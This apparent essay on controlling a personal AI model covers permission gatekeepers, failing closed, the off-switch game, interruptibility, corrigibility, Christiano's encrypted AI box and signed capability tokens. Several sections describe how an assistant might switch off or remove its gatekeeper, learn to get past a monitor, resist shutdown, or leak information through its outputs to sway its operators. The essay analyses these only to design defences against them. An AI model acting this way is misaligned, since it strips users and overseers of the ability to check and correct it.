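An assistant can change its own checks without a hostile motive. In the tool-settings experiment by Dabas and colleagues, memories of a self-reliant user led agents to remove approval steps. An overeager assistant might likewise treat a blocked payment as a software fault and look for the setting that fixes it.

Anthropic includes a rule that blocks an agent from modifying its own permission settings. But the gatekeeper has to enforce this rule, and a gatekeeper that misses some dangerous actions could also miss the one that switches it off. It would then fail to catch any later dangerous actions.

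The settings, like the ethics database, are safer stored where the assistant has no permission to write. The computer then blocks any change the assistant attempts, without anyone having to judge it. This protection has to cover the gatekeeper's program, rules, list of trusted accounts and log, since changing any one of them could have the same effect as switching the gatekeeper off.

### Failing closed

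A gatekeeper can also crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. If the access layer fails open, it carries out actions without approval, and the user may not notice for weeks that the gatekeeper is broken. Failing closed prevents this by blocking any action the gatekeeper hasn't approved.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if auto mode is unavailable, a Claude Code session that should start in it starts in manual mode instead, which relies on a person's approval. This is better than running with no check, but the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so manual approval is a weak substitute for the automatic check when the assistant handles payments.

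An assistant also needs to know why an action did not go through. OpenAI reports a timeout separately from a denial, and tells its coding agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action was unsafe. Without that distinction, an assistant that learns could conclude from an hour's outage that its user no longer wants bills paid.

A gatekeeper may appear to be running when it isn't working. Before each test, guardscope tries an action that the control must refuse, and starts the test only after confirming that the action was refused and the refusal was logged. A personal assistant's access layer could run the same check every morning with a payment to a dummy account.

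Repeated denials can be another sign of trouble. After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Anthropic's auto mode stops Claude from continuing by itself and returns control to the user. If no user is available, the session ends. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an assistant would make about 5,000 harmless requests before reaching 20 false denials, so the limit rarely interrupts harmless work. At a rate of 8.5%, it would reach the limit after only about 235 harmless requests.

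The limit matters because each retry gives the gatekeeper another chance to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions and judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%$$

With 20 attempts, the chance is about 98%. Real verdicts on similar requests are not independent, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, a payment tool should allow fewer attempts than a coding agent, because one success could empty an account.

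Retries are still useful, because the coding agent at OpenAI finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. A designer could keep much of that benefit by allowing one retry for a payment and several for a draft email.

Failing closed, which means blocking actions when the gatekeeper fails, can also do harm. If the gatekeeper breaks on the day the rent is due, the user may have to pay a late fee. An attacker who can crash the gatekeeper can stop the assistant from doing anything. It therefore makes sense to let harmless actions, such as reading the calendar, continue during an outage, but to hold payments and alert the user.

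### The off-switch game

Whether an assistant has a reason to keep its gatekeeper depends on what it believes about its own judgment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *The Off-Switch Game* with a simple model of a robot and a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but isn't sure what that is.

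If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting. It gets to carry out good actions, and the person stops the bad ones. In general, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

Here *U* is the action's value to the person, π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and *E* is the average over the robot's beliefs. When Δ is positive, the robot does best to leave the off switch working.

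The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is completely certain of the action's value has reason to wait only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

A gatekeeper can take the person's place in this game. Suppose a payment is worth +10 if it is good, −20 if it is bad and 0 if the gatekeeper blocks it. If the assistant believes the payment is good with probability *p*, acting unchecked is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*). With a gatekeeper, the value is

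$$V = 10p(1 - f_+) - 20(1-p)f_-$$

where *f*<sub>+</sub> is the false-positive rate and *f*<sub>−</sub> the false-negative rate. The table uses the two pairs of error rates from auto mode's March tests.

| Assistant's confidence | No gatekeeper | Gatekeeper with 0.4% false positives, 17% false negatives | Gatekeeper with 8.5% false positives, 6.6% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 5.95 | 6.01 |
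| 99% | 9.70 | 9.83 | 9.05 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.95 | 9.14 |

When the assistant is 70% confident, either gatekeeper is well worth keeping. At 99%, the more cautious one blocks so many good payments that the assistant would expect to do better without it. The confidence level at which the assistant would start to prefer having no gatekeeper is about 95.6% for the cautious one and about 99.8% for the other.

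The assistant's confidence may be wrong. Suppose it is 99% confident that each payment is good, but only 70% are. It calculates a gain of about 0.65 per payment from removing the cautious gatekeeper, but the user loses about 5. Continuous learning could make this overconfidence more likely, because each month of memories gives the assistant more reasons to be confident about its user, and those memories can include false beliefs and old habits. Even accurate learning reduces the advantage of waiting, because the assistant has less left to learn from the gatekeeper's decision.

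The assistant has more reason to keep the gatekeeper when mistakes cost more. If a bad payment costs 2,000 instead of 20, the assistant has reason to keep even the cautious gatekeeper until it is 99.95% confident. A designer could therefore reserve cautious settings for large payments and use more permissive ones for routine bills.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. This is a reason not to build assistants that are always unsure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too inefficient to help.

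The game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Language models also don't necessarily calculate expected values before they act. The game shows one reason an assistant might remove a gatekeeper, but it can't predict how often a real assistant would act on it.

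### Learning from interruptions

An assistant can learn to avoid being switched off even if it never considers its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owner. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside just to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Not counting the walk outside, carrying boxes earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

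A personal assistant could learn a similar lesson. If the gatekeeper often blocks payments, the assistant might stop offering to pay bills and sort newsletters instead.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm learns. Two standard algorithms keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

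$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the robot will choose the best next action, so it can still learn how valuable the job would be without interruptions. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, even if a person forced it, so its estimates include the effects of interruptions. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it replaces the forced action in its update with the one the robot would have chosen.

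The proofs for these algorithms assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other, and interruptions that leave the robot enough chances to explore. A user's life doesn't fit those assumptions well, since an assistant that empties the wrong account can't go back and try again. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in this way. These methods include the policy-gradient algorithms that developers commonly use to train language models.

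### Keeping verdicts out of the training data

A gatekeeper's verdict can help the assistant finish its current task safely, but it causes problems if the assistant permanently learns from it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an assistant that learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to get past the monitor.

The essay therefore recommends keeping the monitor and the learning process separate. One method is to skip the weight update for any output the monitor rejects. The assistant would then continue as if it had never proposed the blocked action, and learn only from what it did next.

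This helps, but the gatekeeper still influences what the assistant learns. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 dangerous actions and the gatekeeper misses 17. Dropping the 83 rejected actions leaves the 17 misses in the training data, and if the user was pleased with the results, the assistant learns to repeat them. Orseau and Armstrong likewise warn that deleting interrupted episodes can bias what an agent learns. A second reviewer, whose verdicts the assistant never sees, could examine the approved actions before any of them enter the training data. It would have to be good at catching what the first gatekeeper misses, which is difficult because language models' errors are correlated.

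The same separation should apply to memory. The assistant can use the reason for a denial until the task ends, but the software should not save a reason such as "the gatekeeper blocks deletions over 1,000 messages" for later sessions. It can still save what the user says. If the user responds to a blocked deletion with "never delete anything from my accountant", that preference is worth keeping and could become a rule in the ethics database.

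An assistant that can't remember the gatekeeper's verdicts may propose the same forbidden action every month, and the gatekeeper will have to block it each time. This repetition is a minor drawback if the gatekeeper catches the action reliably. If it doesn't, a fixed rule in the tool is a better solution than hoping the assistant will learn.

### Corrigibility

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped, while corrigibility is a broader aim. *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) describes corrigibility as safe value change, meaning that the agent has no incentive to avoid or trigger changes to its values.

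Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken. It also preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

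For a personal assistant, the last two requirements are the most demanding. A corrigible assistant that found its gatekeeper had crashed would tell the user, even if it could finish the errand faster without the gatekeeper. If it delegated bill payments to a second agent, it would make sure those payments also went through the gatekeeper.

Nobody has a general method for building such an agent from a goal and a set of rewards. This is hard even in the simplest case, a shutdown button. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, summarises the task as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Soares and colleagues proved that simple rewards can fail in two ways. An agent that earns too little for shutting down has a reason to stop people pressing the button, and one that earns too much has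 a reason to get it pressed, perhaps by alarming people with harmful behaviour.

The payment example has the same problem. When a blocked payment earns 0, a confident assistant has a reason to avoid the gatekeeper. If a blocked payment earned 15 and a successful one 10, the assistant would have a reason to propose payments that it expected the gatekeeper to block. A designer can try to set the reward so that the assistant doesn't care which happens, but it would then have no reason to repair the gatekeeper, so it would still lack one of the four behaviours.

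A penalty for switching the gatekeeper off seems simpler, but it would have to exceed what the assistant expects to gain by doing so. In the earlier example, an assistant at 99% confidence expects to gain 0.65 per payment without the cautious gatekeeper, or 650 over 1,000 payments. Soares and colleagues object to penalties of any size because the agent still has the original incentive and now has a reason to look for whatever the penalty's wording fails to cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

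They also doubt that uncertainty about goals is enough to make an agent defer to people, which puts them at odds with the off-switch game. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and run tests to find out, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. An uncertain agent defers only if it treats a person's objection as evidence about what it should be doing. An assistant that learned to maximise its user's approval could likewise keep learning what pleases the user without questioning whether approval was the right goal.

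These arguments concern agents that maximise a fixed goal, and today's assistants behave less consistently. Training can also make a model behave corrigibly, though without proof that it always will. Until such a proof exists, a designer should assume that the assistant may someday have a reason to remove its gatekeeper, and should keep the means to do so out of its reach.

### The user's right to switch it off

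Corrigibility requires that people can correct an AI system, and the gatekeeper is part of that system. A gatekeeper that nobody could override would sometimes refuse a legitimate payment and leave the user with no remedy. The user also owns the money and the accounts, and will suffer most of the harm if the assistant is too cautious.

A user should be able to stop the assistant immediately, from any device and without giving a reason. Summer Yue could not stop OpenClaw from her phone while it was working through her inbox. Removing the gatekeeper is different because it leaves the assistant running with fewer limits, so it is reasonable to make that slower and harder.

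Most people who want to switch a gatekeeper off probably just want to get past one mistaken refusal. OpenAI lets users of its coding agent approve a recently denied action for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account. A personal assistant could handle a refused payment the same way, so that a false alarm about the electricity bill doesn't lead the user to remove every check on the account.

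Users can reserve the most serious actions for themselves instead of delegating them to the assistant. Anthropic's auto mode never approves an action that falls under a hard deny rule, but users can run the command themselves or leave auto mode. If a personal assistant's gatekeeper refused to send the user's savings to a new account, the user could still make the transfer at the bank, which would be less convenient but would leave them in control of their money.

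Most users are adults who understand their own affairs better than any gatekeeper does, so the example of the toddler in the self-driving car is weak support for stronger limits on users in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restrict the example to people with limited reasoning capacity, and note that it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. A gambler may choose a week's delay before her own betting rule can change, but a company would find it harder to justify imposing that delay on everyone.

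The case for the user's control is weakest when other people bear the harm. A user's right to run their own life doesn't extend to switching off a rule against defrauding pensioners. The basic ethical rules should therefore stay on even when the user relaxes the others.

A thief with the user's password could also ask to switch the gatekeeper off. Anderson's design assumed that the computer could reliably identify every user at all times, which a password alone doesn't achieve. Requiring confirmation on a second device would help, as it would with edits to the rules. Splitting the key that unlocks the settings between the user's phone and the company's server would also help, because neither could use the key alone.

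These limits can't stop someone who controls the whole computer. An OpenClaw owner can delete the gatekeeper and run the assistant without it. Banks and email providers could refuse requests that lack a gatekeeper's approval, but they would then be deciding which assistants people may use.

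## Christiano's cryptographic box: running an untrusted AI under encryption

Every control described so far leaves the assistant running on an ordinary computer, where a capable enough AI might get around the control. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes a much stricter approach, in which the computer runs the AI in encrypted form and people decrypt a result only after it has passed a test. Paul Christiano, who later became an AI alignment researcher, had a hostile superintelligence in mind rather than a household assistant.

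### One message out of the cage

Christiano imagines an AI called Hal that is clever enough to design a safe AI but cannot be trusted. The operators encrypt Hal's code and any information it needs, then run the encrypted code for a fixed time. Hal writes its design to an encrypted output, and the operators then destroy Hal.

An arbiter, a program that tests whether the design is safe, examines the encrypted output and produces one encrypted bit, which the operators decrypt. If the bit is 0, they stop. If it is 1, they run the new AI, also under encryption, and decrypt only its message.

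Hal would have to break the encryption to affect the outside world while running. If it could make the processor give off a particular pattern of radio waves, for example, an observer could tell Hal's encrypted run from that of a harmless program, which the encryption is supposed to make infeasible for anyone without the secret key.

This argument depends on the operators following the procedure. One reader pointed out that someone holding the key might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. The encryption also doesn't prove that the computer ran the right program, as Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Cerium*. A dishonest operator could therefore skip the arbiter.

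### Arithmetic on encrypted bits

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without being able to read it. The toy scheme below is a tiny relative of the one that van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2009) describe in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*. The secret key is *p* = 101, and a bit *m* becomes the number

$$c = 101q + 2r + m$$

where *q* and *r* are random whole numbers. To encrypt 1, take *q* = 7 and *r* = 3, which gives 714. To encrypt 0, take *q* = 5 and *r* = 2, which gives 509. To decrypt, divide by 101 and keep the remainder, then divide that by 2 and keep the remainder again. For 714 the remainders are 7 and then 1. For 509 they are 4 and then 0.

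Someone who doesn't know the key can still add and multiply the encrypted numbers:

| Operation | Result | Remainder modulo 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714 + 509 | 1,223 | 11 | 1 |
| 714 × 509 | 363,426 | 28 | 0 |

Adding performs XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Multiplying performs AND, which gives 1 only when both are 1. Programmers can build any computation on bits from these two operations and the constant 1.

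The arbiter could use the same arithmetic to hide rejected answers. If its encrypted verdict is *t*, the computer can multiply every bit of the AI's output by *t*. A verdict of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a verdict of 0 replaces it with zeros. An operator who decrypts only the product never sees a rejected answer.

### Noise and how to remove it

The remainder modulo 101 is called noise, and decryption works only while the noise stays below 101. The two encrypted bits start with noise of 7 and 4, and their product has noise of 28. Multiplying that product by 714 again raises the noise to 28 × 7 = 196. Dividing 196 by 101 leaves 95, an odd number, so the result decrypts to 1. The correct answer, 1 AND 0 AND 1, is 0.

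If the noise starts at size *B* and the computer multiplies numbers with equal noise for *L* rounds, the result is correct only if

$$B^{2^L} < p$$

With *B* = 7, the key 101 allows one round, because 49 is below 101 but 2,401 is not. A 1,000-bit key allows only eight rounds, which is far too few for a language model.

Craig Gentry overcame this limit with a technique called bootstrapping. The computer receives an encrypted copy of the secret key and uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with less noise, so the computation can continue. Bootstrapping is slow, and it requires the further assumption that publishing an encrypted copy of the key is safe.

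The toy is completely insecure, because a computer could try every possible key in an instant. Without noise, the two encrypted numbers would be 707 and 505, whose greatest common divisor is 101. Real versions use enormous numbers and rely on the unproven assumption that it is hard to find a hidden number from a list of its near-multiples.

### Does the test already exist?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, objected that the arbiter needs a reliable test of whether an AI is friendly. He thought people were very unlikely to be able to verify a finished mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly AI themselves. The proofs he had in mind were for preserving the good intentions of an AI's builders as it modified itself, and would not show whether a program written by someone else had good intentions.

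Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people could require Hal to supply a proof along with its design. The arbiter would only have to check each step. But the proof would still require a formal definition of friendliness, and Christiano conceded that writing one might be as hard as the original problem. He also added a note to the essay saying that the box was a general method of quarantine, useful for any problem whose answer software can check.

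This is a good defence of the cryptography but not much help to a personal assistant. The assistant's arbiter would have to enforce rules such as "do not mislead my friends", which are no easier to interpret when encrypted.

### What a released answer can do

An answer can pass the test and still give the AI influence. Suppose the AI is asked for a meeting time that suits six people, and 16 times would work. Its choice among them carries 4 bits of information, which it could use for its own ends. Asking for the earliest suitable time removes that choice, because only one answer is correct. But few of an assistant's tasks can be narrowed to one correct answer. An email to a friend, for example, can be worded in countless acceptable ways.

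Even one bit of output may be too much if people badly want it to be 1. One reader suggested that Hal's best strategy might be to fail, since the operators might then try again with more computing power.

Other readers expected Hal to corrupt the arbiter. Christiano compared the AI's output to a slip of paper passed out of the cage to a censor. The arbiter, which plays the censor's role, can be a program simple enough for people to prove how it will behave, and he advised against using one too complex to verify. A language model would be too complex.

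One reader proposed using two different arbiters, reasoning that if each had a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw, there would be only a 25% chance that both did. Another replied that nobody could know the flaws were independent, and the experiments on correlated errors between language models support that doubt.

### The search for perfect secrecy

Ordinary homomorphic encryption could fail if someone found a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023) aimed to remove that risk with a scheme for quantum computers. The encrypted data would reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, and programs would run at most three times slower. Lysandre Terrisse planned to have a computer check the proof.

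Terrisse still gave the box only about a 5% chance of holding a superintelligence, because even a perfect proof doesn't cover the machine that runs the program. In 1943, for example, a Bell Labs researcher noticed that a cipher machine was giving off radio signals that revealed the messages it encrypted, even though it used the one-time pad, a cipher with a proof of perfect secrecy. Terrisse also worried that people might one day lock conscious AIs in such boxes.

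The quantum scheme had a flaw that let an observer extract information about the program, as Terrisse reported in *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026). The paper instead proposes secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s. It splits each secret among three computers so that none of them learns anything alone.

To share the secret number 4, for example, the owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 4 + 3*x*. The three computers receive the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 2 modulo 11. One computer can't work out the secret from its share, because every possible secret has a line through that point. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. The computers can add two secrets by adding their own shares. Multiplying their shares gives points on a parabola, so they have to exchange messages to get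 back to a line.

In a demonstration, this method ran the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, about three times slower than normal. But all three "computers" were lists inside one program. Terrisse recommends keeping real computers at least a kilometre apart to prevent leaks, so each layer of AND operations would have to wait for a message to travel between them. For a task with 10,000 layers, the travel time would add about 0.03 seconds at one kilometre, but more than eight minutes between opposite sides of the Earth. These figures leave out the time needed to send the data, which could be long for a language model. Anyone who controlled two of the computers could also combine their shares and read everything.

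The arbiter's problems remain even if secrecy is perfect. Terrisse doesn't think running a superintelligence is ever useful and would prefer to release no output.

### What encrypted language models cost in 2026

Christiano admitted in 2010 that homomorphic encryption was very inefficient but expected it to improve over years and decades. Researchers now run real language models with it. They usually measure how long a model takes to process a prompt of 128 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

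Without encryption, Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, does this in about 0.03 seconds on one H100, a data-centre chip. With encryption, the system built by Jayashankar and colleagues took 370 seconds on the same kind of chip. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 94.5 seconds, or 25.3 seconds on eight chips. That is impressive progress within a year, but one chip still takes roughly 3,000 times as long as it would without encryption.

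Writing a reply is much slower than reading a prompt. Most systems return each new token to the user, who decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it back. This would defeat the purpose of the box, because every token would leave the box before the arbiter had examined it. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) keeps the whole process under encryption. The computer can't see which token the model has chosen, so it must process the entire vocabulary at every step.

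With GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, their system took 1.29 hours to produce the first token and about nine minutes for each later token. They project at least 0.44 hours per token for Llama-3-8B. At that rate, a 30-token request to pay the electricity bill would take at least 13 hours, not counting the time to read the prompt. The projection also assumes a context of only 32 tokens, which is shorter than most emails.

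The encrypted model's output can also differ from the original's because it approximates some calculations. In a test on a tiny model with prompts of 40 to 52 tokens, the output differed from the unencrypted model's at one prompt length. One wrong token in a payment request could change the amount.

Christiano's box would need more computation than these figures suggest. These systems leave the model's weights readable because their purpose is to hide the user's prompt from the company running the model. Christiano's box has to encrypt the AI itself, so the computer would have to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted data. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two encrypted values takes substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted value by an unencrypted one.

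*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates a slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and argues that the box will not be practical in time to matter. Its formula doubles the computing time with each additional step in a chain of calculations, which seems too pessimistic, because bootstrapping exists to avoid such growth. In the formula that Kanpak and Unat tested, the number of bootstraps rises in proportion to the number of layers in the model. The essay's economic argument is stronger. Even a tenfold increase in cost would deter companies that compete on price and speed, and the increase with current systems is far larger.

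### An assistant that acts all day

Hal sends out one answer and is then destroyed, but a personal assistant has to read new mail, act, learn from the result and act again. Each action means decrypting another output. If an assistant takes 100 actions a day and has about 1,000 acceptable ways to carry out each one, its choices carry about 1,000 bits a day. Terrisse thought 65,536 bits, or about 8,000 characters of text, would be more than enough to persuade someone to open the box. The assistant would pass that total in 66 days. The comparison is crude, since the assistant can't argue through the timing of a payment as it can in an email, but it would see how people responded and could adjust.

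Learning inside the box is possible in principle. *Felid* (2026) presents a way to fine-tune a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on encrypted data. But an untrusted AI that kept its memory between answers could carry out a plan over many small outputs. Christiano prevented this by destroying Hal.

The box also guards against dangers such as an AI making its processor emit radio waves, whereas today's assistants cause harm by sending the wrong email or paying a forged bill. An ordinary sandbox and an access layer that holds the passwords can block those actions with a tiny fraction of the computation.

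Encryption could still protect privacy by letting a company run the assistant without reading the user's mail. The company's safety checks could not read the mail either, unless they also ran under encryption. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes such a check against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. It is the closest current equivalent to Christiano's arbiter, though it guards against hostile users rather than a hostile model. Secure hardware also protects privacy and is faster, but the user has to trust the chip.

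### A language model as keeper of private data

*AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025) proposes almost the opposite approach for problems that are too large or complicated for current cryptography. People would let a capable model read the data, rather than hide it from the model, and trust the model to reveal only what is needed.

Suppose a buyer will pay up to £400 for a bicycle and the seller will accept £350. Cryptography can show that a deal is possible without revealing either figure, because this only requires comparing two numbers. It is much harder to write a circuit that uses two people's diaries, messages and health records to decide whether they would enjoy a holiday together. A language model could attempt that from a request in plain English. It could also tell a friend that the user is busy on Saturday without mentioning that the reason is a hospital appointment.

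In return, the user gives up proof that private information will stay private. Under homomorphic encryption, the computer can't reveal a secret to a stranger because it can't read the secret itself. A language model that has read the hospital letter, however, might reveal its contents in response to a cleverly worded question or a forged message from a relative. Tests can estimate how often this happens, but they can't rule it out.

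Simple code can recover some of the lost protection by limiting what the keeper may send. If the keeper can answer questions about the calendar only with "free" or "busy", no wording of a question will make it disclose the reason for an appointment. The code should also limit how many questions each person can ask, because 48 of them would map a whole day in half-hour slots.

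## Signed permissions and keys the assistant never holds

Christiano's box runs an untrusted AI under encryption. A personal assistant can rely on cryptography that needs much less computation, as long as the access layer keeps the bank password and pays only when it receives an approval that the assistant can't forge.

Most agents today hold the password or access key themselves, so a single planted instruction can give an attacker lasting control of an account. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure" and cites an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for AI agents, which found that 520 of them leaked credentials.

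### Signatures and capability tokens

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Software first runs the message through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and then signs the fingerprint.

In a toy version of the RSA method, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign a request with fingerprint 4, the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To check the signature, anyone can raise 16 to the third power and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. If someone alters the request and its fingerprint becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits because anyone who can factor the larger public number, here 33, can find the private key.

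A capability token is a signed permission for a stated action. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) contrasts it with an access control list, which a service consults to see who may do what. The token states the agent's identity, the service it applies to and any limits, so the service can check the token without consulting a list.

*AgentCap* (2026) sets out how an agent may pass part of its permission to a helper. The helper's token, marked with a prime, must satisfy

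$$a' = a,\quad r' = r,\quad b' \le b,\quad e' \le e,\quad d' < d$$

Here *a* is the action, *r* the account or file it applies to, *b* the number of uses, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further times an agent may pass the permission on. An assistant that may make three payments to the electricity company by Friday can give a helper a token for one payment by Wednesday, but not one for four payments or one that expires on Saturday. A gateway also checks that nobody has cancelled the token and that it has uses left, because the signed text can't record cancellations or past uses.

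### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the macaroon, the standard example of a token whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

Suppose a mail service wants the assistant to archive newsletters and do nothing else. It calculates three codes:

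$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \textit{id})$$

$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"folder = newsletters"})$$

$$s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, \text{"action = archive"})$$

Only the mail service holds the secret *K*, and *id* is a random label. The assistant receives the label, the two conditions and *s*<sub>2</sub>. When the assistant presents them, the service recalculates the chain from *K* and checks that the last code matches *s*<sub>2</sub> and that both conditions hold.

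The assistant can add the condition "before 6 p.m." by using *s*<sub>2</sub> as the key for a fourth code, then give the result to a helper without contacting the mail service. To remove "action = archive", it would need *s*<sub>1</sub>, which it never received. Adding "action = delete" wouldn't let it delete mail, because every condition must hold and no action is both archiving and deleting. The macaroon protects the inbox only if the service or the access layer adds the important conditions before the assistant gets it.

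A condition can also require fresh proof from another party, so the mail service could require the gatekeeper's approval for each deletion. Macaroons take so little computation to create that they can expire within seconds, which leaves a thief little time to use a stolen one.

The main weakness of macaroons is that checking one requires the secret *K*, so anyone who can check one can also forge one, as *AIP* (2026) points out. This is harmless when the mail service checks its own macaroons, but if a bank, a shop and a gatekeeper must all check the same permission, public-key signatures are safer. *CAPMAS* (2026), which uses macaroons to pass narrower permissions between agents, mentions Biscuit, a similar token that uses public keys.

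### One payment, two signatures

A macaroon doesn't change when someone uses it, so it can't by itself enforce a limit of one payment. To avoid paying the $84 electricity bill twice, the access layer needs a record of which approvals it has already used.

The access layer starts by issuing a random number *r* that works once and expires after five minutes. The assistant's software writes a request *o* containing the action, the company's account number and the exact amount. It signs the request with its own key, which proves where the request came from but approves nothing. The gatekeeper checks the request against the ethics database and, if it approves, signs with a key that the assistant can't reach. Both signatures cover the same fingerprint, in a slightly simplified version of the formula in SUDP:

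$$\beta = H(r \,\|\, H(o))$$

*H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The access layer recalculates β from the request it received. It pays only if both signatures match and *r* is unused and still valid.

| What happens | What the access layer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked assistant changes $84 to $840 after approval | The gatekeeper's signature doesn't match the new fingerprint | No payment |
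| The assistant sends an old approval again | Someone has already used *r* | No payment |
| The gatekeeper has crashed, or someone has removed it | The second signature is missing | No payment |
| The gatekeeper approves a forged $84 bill | Both signatures match and *r* is unused | The thief gets $84 |

The access layer should mark *r* as used before it contacts the bank. If it then crashes, the worst result is an unpaid bill and a second request. If it contacted the bank first and crashed before marking *r*, the bill could be paid twice. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) notes that checking a proof requires no memory but preventing its reuse does. An access layer restored from yesterday's backup would have no record of the numbers used today, which is a good reason to let approvals expire within minutes.

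Each request also needs one exact written form. If the gatekeeper reads "1.000" as one dollar and the access layer reads it as a thousand, both signatures match but the payment is wrong. *Faramesh* (2026) addresses a related problem by converting differently worded requests into a standard form before hashing them, so any change in meaning requires a new decision.

The design by Yu and colleagues is very similar to this one, except that the user normally approves the exact request, using a passkey, a key that stays inside a phone or security device. This approval also releases the key that decrypts the stored bank password. Without approval, the access layer can't decrypt the password, so the system fails closed even if a programmer forgot to write a check. For low-risk actions, such as reading the inbox, the user can sign a standing approval instead.

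With a simulated passkey, a complete request took 1.21 milliseconds, 0.76 more than using the password directly. This excludes the time a person needs to read the request, which is the larger burden if the assistant asks often. A gatekeeper could approve requests in the user's place, but designing suitable signing devices for AI approvers is still an open problem.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed approvals, called mandates, for shopping. An "open" mandate records the user's limits before the agent has chosen a purchase, and a "closed" mandate covers the specific purchase. The AP2 specification requires deterministic code to validate both, even when an AI agent does the rest of the work.

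### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A passport might allow payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. Before each action, the agent's software pauses while a program checks the passport's signature and compares the action with the limits and a set of rules. The program refuses the action if the passport has expired or the rules are missing, and it signs a record of every decision.

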